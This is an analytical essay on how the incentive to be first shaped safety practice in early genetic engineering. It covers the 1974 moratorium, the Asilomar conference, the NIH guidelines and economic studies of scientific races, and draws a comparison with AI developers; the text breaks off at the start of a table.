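# Incentives for fast, lightly supervised development: the case of genetic engineering and what it suggests for AI

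## The technique, the pause and the first rules in genetic engineering

Genetic engineering is the deliberate alteration of an organism's hereditary material. Breeders had changed plants and animals for thousands of years by choosing which ones to cross, but in the early 1970s biologists in California learned to cut out single pieces of hereditary material and join them to pieces from an unrelated species. Biologists who could do this soon began to ask whether some experiments were too dangerous. They stopped part of the work in 1974 and met in 1975 to decide how to restart it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of the research, issued the first detailed rules.

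People who develop a new technology often gain by moving quickly, bear little of the harm if it goes wrong, and help to write the rules that bind them. One would expect them to move fast and accept little supervision. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now work under similar incentives. Genetic engineering is an older case with an unusually full record, so we can check how far its developers behaved this way.

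### How bacteria copy a foreign gene

DNA, the hereditary material, is a long molecule of two strands wound around each other. Each strand is a sequence of four chemical units, or bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T. A on one strand always pairs with T on the other, and C with G, so each strand's sequence determines the other's. A gene is a stretch of DNA that, in the simplest case, carries the instructions for one protein. Most of a bacterium's genes are on a large chromosome, but many bacteria also carry plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that replicate separately and can often pass from one bacterium to another. Genes for antibiotic resistance commonly spread this way.

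A restriction enzyme is a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. Bacteria use these enzymes as a defence against invading DNA. The most important one here was EcoRI, which a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated in 1972 from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). EcoRI cuts the two strands of the sequence GAATTC at slightly different points, which leaves each end with a short single-stranded tail, AATT. At Stanford University, Janet Mertz and Ronald Davis found that these tails stick to one another. Since every piece of DNA cut by EcoRI has the same tail, a fragment from a frog will stick to a fragment from a bacterium as readily as to another fragment from a frog. Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms in this way, usually so that bacteria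 can copy it.

Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who helped start the debate about hazards, described the standard procedure in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). Researchers take a plasmid or viral DNA to serve as the carrier, called the vector. They cut it open with a restriction enzyme, cut the foreign DNA so that it has matching ends, and mix the two. These "sticky" ends pair up, and another enzyme, ligase, seals the joins. The researchers then put the recombined molecule into a living cell, the host, and let the host grow. The vector's DNA contains what the host needs to copy it, so the host copies the foreign piece too. *E. coli* can divide about every twenty minutes, so one molecule can become roughly a billion overnight.

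Only a few bacteria in a dish take up the plasmid. To find them, researchers use a plasmid that carries an antibiotic-resistance gene and then add the antibiotic, which kills the other bacteria. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used roughly this method in 1973, when they joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Soon afterwards they and their colleagues inserted DNA from the clawed frog *Xenopus*, and the bacteria made the corresponding RNA, the molecule that cells use as a working copy of a gene.

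### What biologists feared

Most of the worry came from the choice of host, a strain of *E. coli* called K-12. A hospital at Stanford had cultured it from a patient in the 1920s, and its relatives live in everybody's intestines. For harm to reach the public, several things had to happen in turn. A worker had to swallow or inhale some of the bacteria, which then had to survive long enough in the gut to transfer their plasmid to a hardier strain. That strain had to spread, and the foreign gene had to do something harmful inside it. Nobody had measured the probability of the whole sequence, and biologists disagreed about nearly every step. K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy bowel, as Singer pointed out, but it stays alive on its way through, which leaves time for a transfer.

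Genes from tumour viruses caused the most alarm. The monkey virus SV40 produces tumours in hamsters and makes cultured human cells look like tumour cells. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with it. The data available by 1973 showed no change in their cancer rates, but biologists agreed that a fuller search was still necessary. People also worried that genes for bacterial toxins might turn a harmless gut bacterium into a dangerous one, and that the antibiotic-resistance genes that made the technique convenient could spread to disease-causing bacteria and make antibiotics ineffective against them. Another concern was "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cut up an animal's entire DNA and cloned the fragments without knowing what they contained. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, counts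 eleven hazards under discussion by 1973, including damage to crops and harmful immune reactions.

Laboratory habits made all this more plausible. Many of the newcomers had trained as biochemists and had little experience with germs. They handled viruses on open benches and moved cultures by sucking them into a glass pipette, with a plug of cotton between the liquid and the mouth. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, describes these habits in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He adds that any worries these researchers had were mostly about keeping a competitive edge, and that their technique often showed it. Fredrickson issued the first rules himself, so he is not a neutral source, but the remark is unflattering to the field he was defending.

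### From a telephone call to a moratorium

On 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg's group was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a tumour virus, to bacterial genes, and Mertz, then his graduate student, had described the plan at a course where Pollack taught. Pollack objected to putting the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in people. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other biologists, and that autumn he told his co-workers to postpone that step.

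Berg also arranged a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, held in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 100 scientists attended. They reviewed the known viruses and found no evidence that any had caused cancer in humans. During the discussion, Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, answered that the dead could easily be people who had no connection to the experiments and would get none of the fame.

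Recombinant DNA itself became the issue in June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, one of a series of informal research meetings in New England. Boyer reported what EcoRI could do, and somebody in the audience remarked that it was now possible to combine any DNA. Two participants asked the chairs, Singer and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the dangers. The chairs found half an hour on the last morning, when many people had left. Those who remained voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to set up a study committee. They also decided, by a slim majority, to make the request public, and *Science* printed it in September.

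The Academy turned to Berg. He gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for one day in April 1974, and the result appeared in *Science* on 26 July. It carried eleven signatures, among them those of Watson, Boyer and Cohen, and people have called it the Berg letter ever since. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

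- Type 1: making new plasmids that could bring antibiotic resistance or toxin production into bacteria that lacked it, or that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways not already found in nature.
- Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that replicates on its own, such as a plasmid.

The group asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. Such plans covered a much larger set of experiments, and the group's members had disagreed about how dangerous these were. The group also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

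The letter proposed a moratorium, which is an agreed halt to a stated class of work until a stated condition is met. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate methods for preventing the spread of the molecules. The signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the halt would delay worthwhile experiments and might end some of them.

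The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and "universally observed". That is probably close to the truth, but no inspectorate existed to confirm it, and the halt was narrower than the phrase "a moratorium on recombinant DNA research" suggests. Money and reputation helped secure compliance. One commercial supplier shipped restriction enzymes with a printed notice that buyers were not to use them for the deferred experiments. The French government's research-funding body imposed similar limits through grant review. The Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments in Britain, where the public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in March 1973 and two people had died.

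### The Asilomar conference of February 1975

The international meeting opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975 and lasted three and a half days. Berg chose the guests himself after asking colleagues for names. By Peterson's count, 83 molecular biologists came from the United States and 50 from other countries, along with 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. The journalists had to agree to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Critics later faulted the selection, since few of those present had much experience with infectious disease and nobody represented the public.

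In his opening remarks, David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, limited the meeting to discussing how to do the research safely. He excluded the questions of whether to do it at all and how to prevent its use in biological warfare. He also reminded the participants that if they failed to agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

The scientists disagreed about how strict the rules should be. A working group on plasmids had sorted experiments into six classes of hazard and wanted to ban the most hazardous class. A group on animal viruses thought the existing safety rules for tumour viruses were enough for most purposes. One of its members, Andrew Lewis of NIH, disagreed and wrote a minority report on his own, asking that such work wait for safer vectors. Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, now wanted to end the moratorium without adopting the plasmid group's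 categories, and Singer asked him what had changed.

There was very little new evidence about the hazards, but people could now see a way to work around their ignorance. Until then, they had mostly discussed physical containment, which means keeping organisms in with safety cabinets, filters and restricted rooms. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, pressed for biological containment, which means using bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A group of virus specialists stayed up that night and had drafted a design for a safer vector by morning. Berg later recalled that the turning point in the debate was another suggestion, to estimate the risk of each type of experiment and scale the precautions to it, which gave people an alternative to allowing everything or banning everything.

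On the third evening, the lawyer Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that public bodies would insist on a say in the matter. Another lawyer, Roger Dworkin of Indiana University, explained that a court might hold them liable for negligence, or even without fault, and that the Department of Labor might regulate their laboratories as workplaces. According to Fredrickson, the scientists came away more determined to stand together and show that they could finish what they had begun. The prospect of outside control and of paying for harm to others thus pushed them to write stricter rules of their own, and to do so quickly.

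The organisers wrote a provisional statement overnight. The next morning Brenner forced a vote on a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." The participants voted overwhelmingly in favour. They then argued about details for hours, and just before lunch Berg asked for a vote on the whole statement. Witnesses counted four or five hands against. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg raised theirs, and Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky later said that they had too. Watson thought the restrictions excessive, Lederberg had warned that they might harden into law, and Cohen protested that he had not seen the wording, so the vote did not pit a cautious minority against a reckless majority. The majority was not entirely firm either. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections who thought the whole meeting faintly comic,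 voted yes because he had not had time to think the statement through.

The published version kept the principle of matching precautions to risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment, from ordinary clean practice, with no eating or smoking, to sealed laboratories with airlocks and compulsory showers. Scientists could now clone DNA from animal viruses, the work covered by Type 2, but only in moderate-risk facilities and in most cases only with weakened bacteria and vectors. The statement still ruled out cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that might make a harmful product. The moratorium was meant to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had better ways of preventing spread. The conference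 acted on the second condition, relying partly on weakened bacteria and vectors that were still being developed.

### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The day after the conference, NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It then spent most of a year turning the statement into more exact rules. On 23 June 1976, NIH (1976) announced the resulting *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* and noted that Asilomar would have allowed research under less strict conditions.

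The guidelines assigned each permitted experiment with *E. coli* both a physical containment level, P1 to P4, and a biological one, EK1 to EK3, so that if one barrier failed, the other would remain.

| Level | What it involved |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 and P3 | Added equipment and procedures, such as safety cabinets and rooms at lower air pressure than the rest of the building; stricter at P3 |
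| P4 | An isolated facility built for maximum containment |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, with plasmids that cannot start their own transfer or with a well-studied bacterial virus |
| EK2 | Bacteria or vectors weakened by mutation, with laboratory tests to show that they do not persist outside special conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or primates |

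The biological scale was harder to satisfy than it looks, because somebody had to create the organisms and the director of NIH had to certify them. Singer reported that by January 1977 NIH had certified one weakened strain of *E. coli* for use with two plasmids, and one weakened virus. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system.

Six kinds of experiment remained forbidden for the time being. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or from certain tumour viruses, and they could not clone genes for very potent toxins such as those of botulism, diphtheria or snake venom. They could not make plant diseases more virulent or widen the range of plants they attacked. They also could not give microbes a drug resistance that the microbes do not acquire naturally, if that might undermine treatment. The guidelines banned any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment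 and kept the ten-litre limit for harmful products, with exceptions possible where the committee saw a direct benefit to society.

The drafters reasoned that when nobody can estimate a hazard well, precautions should start strict and be relaxed only when relevant evidence supports it. They also provided for a review at least once a year, but NIH did not complete the first revision until the end of 1978. That revision loosened many of the requirements.

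### What counts as supervision

Supervision here means checks by someone other than the developer, backed by the power to delay, change or stop the work. A laboratory that takes every precaution on its own initiative is therefore careful but unsupervised.

Licences, funding conditions and professional norms differ in who enforces them and whom they reach. Under a licence, the law forbids an activity to anyone without permission, which an authority can refuse or withdraw. A funding condition applies only to people who take the funder's money, and the usual penalty is losing it. A professional norm is an expectation among colleagues, and someone who breaks it risks disapproval and perhaps a damaged career. In 1970, as Peterson points out, American scientists mostly ran their laboratories as they saw fit. Government set mandatory safety standards in only three main areas: radioactive materials,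 tumour-causing viruses and research on human subjects.

In the United States, at least, the 1974 moratorium was a professional norm, and the Berg letter gave nobody the power to order a laboratory to stop. The 1976 guidelines were a condition of funding. They were not law, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained, but an agency could enforce them against researchers who received federal money. The original version bound only research that NIH supported, so a company that paid for its own experiments could ignore it.

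Supervision is light when the rules are voluntary, largely written by the people they bind, limited to part of the field, or weakly enforced. The guidelines were mandatory for anyone with an NIH grant, but they covered only part of the field, and working scientists did most of the drafting. Enforcement was also weak. NIH had no statutory power to regulate and too few staff to monitor compliance, so it relied on the universities' own committees. The wording was mild too. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the verbs tended to be "shoulds", with some "shalls" added after a public hearing.

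The guidelines were still strict. P4 laboratories were expensive and rare, and the list of forbidden experiments was longer than the one in the Berg letter. For a few years, American genetics had roughly a combination of strict rules and light supervision. Strictness and supervision are easy to confuse because defenders of the scientists' record tend to point to how strict the rules were, while critics point to who wrote and enforced them.

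### The argument from incentives

The suspicion that developers will run fast under light supervision can be set out as an argument with four premises.

- **P1.** The people who set the pace of a new field gain by being first. For a scientist the gain is mainly priority, the credit that goes to whoever first makes a discovery public. For a company it is money.
- **P2.** They bear only part of the harm if something goes wrong. The rest is external harm, which falls on people who neither decide on the work nor profit from it, such as the strangers in Watson's reply to Black.
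- **P3.** They can claim the benefits now, while the hazards stay uncertain until somebody does the work. In 1975 many of the experiments that would have settled how dangerous recombinant bacteria were required making recombinant bacteria.
- **P4.** The people who write the rules share these interests, because they come from the field or depend on its success.

The conclusion is that new fields run fast under light supervision unless something offsets the incentives.

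Without the qualification at the end, the argument is false, because eleven scientists who stood to gain from speed asked everyone, themselves included, to stop. But the qualification could also make the argument impossible to refute, since any instance of restraint can be attributed to some offsetting force after the fact. Avoiding this requires naming the offsetting forces and checking whether they were present. Fear of legislation and lawsuits is one candidate, and the third evening at Asilomar gives some direct evidence for it. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Berg put off his own experiment in 1971 after a colleague telephoned him, when no legislature was paying attention.

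## How scientific careers reward being first

For a scientist, the gain in P1 is mainly priority, the credit for being first. Priority brings citations, which help scientists win grants, promotion and prizes. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that once scientists publish a result, anyone may use it, and all they still own is other people's recognition that they found it.

Curiosity and money also drive research. A scientist who only wanted to know the structure of a protein would be glad to read it in somebody else's paper, but one who wanted credit for finding it would be dismayed. Companies in a patent race want profits, and a patent office decides which of them gets the legal right. For scientific credit, editors, readers and prize committees each decide how much to give, and they can give some to the team that came second. These motives often occur together, as they did in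 the late 1970s, when laboratories raced to clone the insulin gene. The distinction still matters because curiosity alone gives nobody a reason to skip a check in order to finish a week before a rival.

### The choice between better and sooner

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) model this temptation. Two scientists work on the same problem, and neither can see how far the other has got. Each decides how much effort to put into getting the project started, then how long to work on it before publishing. Working longer improves the result, though each extra month adds less than the one before. It also gives the other scientist more time to publish first.

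Suppose that the winner gets full credit for the quality of her work, and that the loser gets a fraction *s* of what the same work would have earned in first place. If *Q* is the quality and *π* the chance of being first, a scientist can expect this much credit:

*Q* × [*π* + (1 − *π*)*s*]

The full model also multiplies this by the importance of the problem and discounts rewards that come later.

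Take an invented example. A scientist can publish after 12 months, with quality 0.7 and a 70% chance of being first, or after 18 months, with quality 0.9 and a 40% chance. Her expected credit is:

- after 12 months: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3*s*) = 0.49 + 0.21*s*
- after 18 months: 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6*s*) = 0.36 + 0.54*s*

If the loser gets nothing, publishing early is better, by 0.49 to 0.36. If the loser gets as much as the winner, waiting is better, by 0.90 to 0.70. Publishing early is better only when *s* is below 0.13/0.33, meaning the loser gets less than about 39% of the winner's credit. So even a very ambitious scientist would wait if her colleagues treated first and second place fairly equally.

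The example holds the rival's plans fixed. In the model the rival makes the same calculation, so both scientists cut their work short by the same amount, and each still has an even chance of winning if both are in the race. Hill and Stein show in an appendix that each of them stops after a time *m* at which

*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r* + *g*(1 − *s*) / (Δ[2 − *g*(1 − *s*)])

The left side is the proportional rate at which the work is improving, which falls over time. On the right, *r* is the rate at which the scientist discounts later rewards, *g* is the probability that a rival has managed to start, and Δ measures how far apart the two starting dates are likely to be. A scientist with no rival stops when the rate of improvement falls to *r*. The second term makes her stop earlier, while the work is still improving quickly. This term is larger when a rival is more likely, when the two probably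 started close together, and when the loser gets less, and it is zero when first and second place earn the same.

Someone who cared only about the knowledge, not who produced it, would stop work at the same point as a scientist with no rival. In the model, rushing is therefore a loss to everyone else, although the paper acknowledges that races can also make people work harder and publish results they might have kept to themselves.

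Scientists get more credit for solving important problems, so more of them put effort into starting work on these problems, and each is more likely to have a rival. They will therefore rush the problems that matter most.

### Evidence from protein structures

Hill and Stein tested this using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules, because it has objective scores for the quality of the work. Most contributors grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern of spots. The scores, which contributors cannot manipulate, measure how fine the detail of each structure is, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside for checking, and how many of the bond angles are implausible.

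The economists estimated the importance of 20,434 structures by predicting their citations from facts known beforehand, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about the protein. The measure is rough, since the predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in how papers rank by citations. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th, initially leaving out the teams that had least to gain from finishing first. Teams were about 60% more likely to race for the more important proteins. They finished those structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

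Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which predicts difficulty well, barely changed the result, which suggests that the pattern does not arise simply because important proteins are harder to solve. Individual laboratory heads also produced worse structures for their important proteins than for their others, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically clear in this comparison.

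The best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, which the first comparison left out. These publicly funded teams were meant to fill gaps in the archive. They published papers on about 19% of their structures, while other scientists published on 83%, so they had less reason to care about priority. The two kinds of team did equally good work on unimportant proteins, but ordinary laboratories did worse than structural-genomics groups on important ones. By comparing how each kind of team's work varied with a protein's importance, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and saved more than four months. Even the structural-genomics groups did somewhat worse on important proteins than on unimportant ones, either because they cared a little about priority or because important proteins are harder.

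These groups also deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, partly because they often wrote no paper. So a laboratory can be fast without being careless, and the damage comes from pressure to stop before the work is ready.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those asked to imagine a project that almost certainly had no competitor expected to spend 17 months on it, while those told to imagine that another team was very probably working on the same thing expected to spend 11. The second group also planned 3.4% fewer checks on average, and 5 to 10% fewer of the more demanding ones, such as repeating the main experiment. Judging by these self-reported plans, scientists seem to give up time much more readily than checks. The economists then extended the survey to other fields, from ecology to condensed-matter physics. They invited nearly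 100,000 researchers and received 8,237 complete answers, in which competition shortened the planned timetable in every field. They did not survey computer scientists, so this is only indirect evidence about the careers of AI researchers.

Later scientists closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality by producing improved versions of the same structures. But improving a structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, at about $120,000 each time. A careful second attempt costs roughly as much as a careful first one would have, so the waste is about the cost of the rushed attempt. On that basis, Hill and Stein estimate that $2.3 to $6.6 billion has been wasted since 1971, or $1.5 to $8.8 billion when they allow for other estimates of what an experiment costs. Much of the burden falls on people who did not choose to hurry, including the funders, who pay twice. It also falls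 on drug designers, who need fine detail, because about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures fall short of the resolution that one published rule of thumb requires for their work.

### What second place costs

The model depends heavily on *s*, the fraction of credit that the loser keeps. Hill and Stein (2025) measured it in a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which competing teams had each deposited the same structure before a rival's version became public. All the teams had essentially finished their work, and the winner was hard to predict, so the difference in their later outcomes is close to the effect of coming second alone.

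The beaten teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, but they were nearly 20% less likely to get into a top-ten journal. Their papers also received 21% fewer citations in the first five years, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school. That difference shrank to 4% once the economists controlled for the journal, so most of the citation loss came from where the papers appeared. Editors therefore control a good part of the reward for being first, and some journals now promise to consider a paper for a set period after a rival has published.

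A loss of 21% means that *s* is about 0.79, twice the level at which rushing would pay in the invented example. At that value, waiting earns about 20% more than publishing early. (Hill and Stein also report that the beaten paper gets 44% of the pair's combined citations, but an equal split on that measure would be 50%, so it should not be set beside the 39%.)

So P1 holds, but more weakly than scientific folklore suggests. Being first helps a scientist's career, but coming second is far from ruinous, and a scientist who knew these figures could often take a few more weeks to work carefully. Most scientists apparently do not know them. When Hill and Stein asked 822 scientists who had published structure papers to imagine being beaten by a competitor, the scientists expected much worse consequences than the record shows.

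| | What scientists expected | What the archive showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being beaten | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

The comparison is imperfect because the respondents may have been remembering projects abandoned early, which never reached the archive. But their answers were still too pessimistic when the economists restricted the data to cases closer to the question they had asked.

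The exaggeration matters because scientists act on what they believe. If they expect to lose 59%, then *s* is 0.41, almost exactly the tipping point in the example. The two plans then differ by about 1%, so a slight preference for earlier rewards is enough to make rushing the better choice. In the equation, when a rival is certain to be in the race, the expected loss makes the extra pressure to stop about three and a half times as strong as the measured loss does. Better information might therefore remove some of the haste without any change in the rules.

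The penalty for losing a race also varies widely. Scientists who lost received 20% fewer citations to their later work on average, but the loss was 34% for newcomers and 16% for veterans. The penalty varied even more with the length of the delay. Losers who published within a month of the winner had no fewer citations, while those about eight months behind had around 50% fewer, though part of this gap may arise because teams with weaker projects take longer to publish. A laboratory that stops for months to think about a hazard faces the longer kind of delay, so the 20% average understates how many citations it can lose by being cautious.

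### When safety takes time

Neither paper measured safety, and a poor-quality protein structure wastes money but does not make bystanders ill. The results bear on dangerous research only if precautions compete with speed as quality does. Precautions probably compete with it more, because they bring scientists less credit. A scientist who improves her work earns some credit for it even when she has no rival. If she builds a better containment room, people outside the laboratory get much of the protection, and she is rarely cited for it. In the model, a scientist without rivals would still take care over her results, but her expected credit would give her no reason to protect other people.

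That is an inference, but some biologists of the period described the conflict in similar terms. At the 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, before his remark about five or ten deaths, Francis Black complained that safety precautions would inevitably reduce the number of grants and increase the time needed to control cancer, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

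Andrew Lewis, the NIH virologist who later wrote the minority report at Asilomar, encountered this impatience. He studied hybrids of SV40, a tumour virus, and an adenovirus, a type of virus that commonly causes respiratory infections in people. Some of the hybrids could multiply without help, and Lewis worried that they might spread SV40 genes among humans. Other virologists wanted the hybrids because they contained different stretches of SV40 and could help show what each stretch did. In the early 1970s James Watson, who directed Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, pressed Lewis to hand over samples, but Lewis wanted recipients to accept safety conditions first.

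Watson was acting on a professional norm as well as ambition. Scientists expect one another to share materials after publishing, because others cannot check or extend the work without them, and someone who keeps a virus to himself also keeps a head start. Lewis was being cautious, but his colleagues could easily mistake his delay for selfishness, and he had to defend it to one of the most powerful people in his field.

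### How Berg's laboratory lost the race to clone a gene

The clearest case of scientists losing priority through caution is the experiment that Robert Pollack objected to in 1971. Janet Mertz told Paul Berg that she would not go on with it, although Berg at first saw no real danger. Besides worrying about the risk of infection, she doubted whether scientists should be developing genetic engineering at all. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she had taken a course in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed the medical, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation.

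She kept working on SV40 by other means, and in 1972 this work led her and Ronald Davis to discover the sticky ends. By June she had used them to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid very efficiently. In theory the product could multiply inside *E. coli*. When she described it at a meeting in August, somebody asked whether she had tried this. She answered that she had put the molecules in an autoclave, a steam steriliser, because of the hazard. Yi points out that she could have been the first person to clone a gene if she had been willing to put them into *E. coli*.

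Mertz and Davis published their method that November. In the same month Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer discussed it at a conference in Hawaii and agreed to try it on Cohen's antibiotic-resistance plasmids. They succeeded by March 1973. Cohen wanted to keep the result quiet until it was in print, but Boyer announced it in June at the Gordon Conference.

John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then saw an opportunity, because he had a very pure sample of ribosomal DNA, which codes for part of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, from the frog *Xenopus*. He had watched Mertz abandon her experiment, and he thought this gene was much less likely to alarm anybody. By October, Morrow, Boyer and Cohen had frog DNA multiplying in bacteria. Berg heard about it only after they had finished. He was upset that his group had lost priority for gene cloning to a collaboration that included his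 own student.

This is roughly what P1 predicts. One laboratory stopped, and others got the credit for work that used a method partly developed there. But they did not perform the experiment that Berg had stopped. Morrow looked for a gene that seemed safer, and frog DNA served the purpose just as well. Cohen and Boyer's first experiment is less reassuring, since it involved resistance to antibiotics, one of the hazards that the Berg letter later singled out. Competition put the group that waited at a disadvantage, but it did not drive everyone towards the most dangerous work.

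A pause that every laboratory in a field observes avoids most of this disadvantage, because nobody falls behind and each can resume in about the same place. This helps explain why ambitious scientists could sign the Berg letter in 1974, even though a pause by one laboratory had already set it back. Signing was easier still for scientists who were ahead, such as Boyer and Cohen, who already had three papers on cloning in print.

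### Who gets credit for caution

Credit for being first comes from a scientist's colleagues, who can also refuse it. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, attempted gene therapy on two patients with beta-thalassaemia, a severe inherited anaemia, one in Jerusalem and the other in Naples. He removed some of their bone marrow, exposed the cells to DNA that included a working copy of the faulty gene, and put the cells back. His university's committee on human experiments had not approved the procedure, and he used recombinant DNA although the hospital in Jerusalem had understood that he would not. The treatment did not help either patient and caused no evident harm.

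Cline stood to gain a great deal, because nobody had yet used recombinant DNA to treat a human disease. The first approved gene-therapy trial did not begin until 1990. He defended his decision on medical grounds, and an outsider cannot tell how much the wish to be first influenced him. After the press reported the story that autumn, he resigned as head of his division and lost research grants, and NIH placed special restrictions on his later work. He Jiankui was also condemned after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Such punishment deters scientists only if they expect to be found out, and in Cline's case it came after he had treated both patients.

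Restraint can also bring honour in a scientific career. Berg lost the race to clone a gene, but he became the best-known representative of scientific responsibility in his field. In 1980 he received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Boyer and Cohen did not share the award. The prize recognised his research on nucleic acids, especially recombinant DNA, and not his caution, but the pause had plainly not ruined his career.

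Berg was already an established professor when he stopped. Mertz, a graduate student, made the same choice sooner and was rewarded much less for it. Historians long described her mainly as the student whose plan had caused the alarm, and her part in making cloning possible received little recognition. Hill and Stein's figures suggest that this difference is common, since newcomers lose about twice as much as veterans when somebody beats them to a result. Caution is therefore a greater career risk for junior scientists, who do much of the work at the bench, than for senior ones.

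## How patents and companies changed the cost of waiting

In 1973, biologists who stopped to consider a hazard risked losing credit for a discovery. By 1977, they might also lose a patent, a consulting fee and shares in a company, though an accident would still have hurt the same people as before.

This matters for P2, the premise that part of the harm is external. Biologists ran some of the risk themselves. Around the time of the 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, Berg had everyone in his laboratory tested for antibodies to SV40. Yi reports that they all had them, so the virus had reached everyone, though nobody had fallen ill. But students and technicians did much of the handling, while the head of the laboratory chose the experiments. Berg told the meeting that anything less than a serious effort to define the hazards would be Russian roulette, played partly with "the welfare of those who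 are less sophisticated in these matters".

### A rule for waiting

Suppose a developer can run a safety test before going ahead, which takes time but makes an accident less likely. The harm avoided is the size of the possible accident multiplied by the fall in its probability. A developer who considers only its own gains and losses waits if its share of the harm avoided is greater than its own loss from the delay. Society should wait if the total harm avoided is greater than everyone's losses from the delay, including the developer's.

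Suppose a developer can delay its product to run a test that cuts the probability of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The test would reduce expected damage by $100 million (1% of $10 billion). The developer would bear 10% of the damage, so the test is worth $10 million to it. Delay would cost it $50 million, mostly because a rival would take its customers, so it goes ahead without the test. Delay would cost society less, say $20 million, because customers would still get the product from the rival, whose gain would cancel most of the developer's loss. Society would therefore be $80 million better off if the developer waited.

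Now suppose that the product is a medicine with no substitute. Patients would go without it during the delay, so the delay would cost society $150 million, with everything else unchanged. Waiting would now leave society $50 million worse off, so the developer is right to go ahead, even though it made the same calculation as before and gave the patients no weight. Showing that a developer bears little of the harm is therefore not enough to show that it is moving too fast, because the cost of delay to other people matters as much.

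Defenders of rapid development can take this further, because innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how little for American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. In his model, an innovator who finds a cheaper way to make something charges the new cost plus a fraction *α* of the saving. If the cost falls from $10 to $8 and *α* is 7%, the price becomes $8.14, and buyers get $1.86 of the $2 saved. Imitators and expiring patents then eat into the innovator's 14 cents. When productivity grows steadily, the extra profit as a share of cost is

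*αh* / (*λ* − *h*)

where *h* is the yearly growth of productivity and *λ* is the yearly rate at which the extra profit erodes. Nordhaus set *λ* at 20%, a rate consistent with data on how often owners renew their patents. From the relation between profit margins and productivity growth, he put *α* at between 5% and 10%. On his estimates innovators end up with about 2.2% of the total gain, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of the work by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

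In each row below, the test avoids $100 million of harm, of which the developer would bear $10 million. If delaying a medicine costs society $150 million and its maker bears only 2.2% of that, the maker loses $3.3 million by waiting. That is less than the $10 million it avoids by testing, so it waits, even though the delay does society more harm than the test prevents.

| | Developer's cost of delay | Everyone's cost of delay | What the developer does | What is better for society |
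|---|---|---|---|---|
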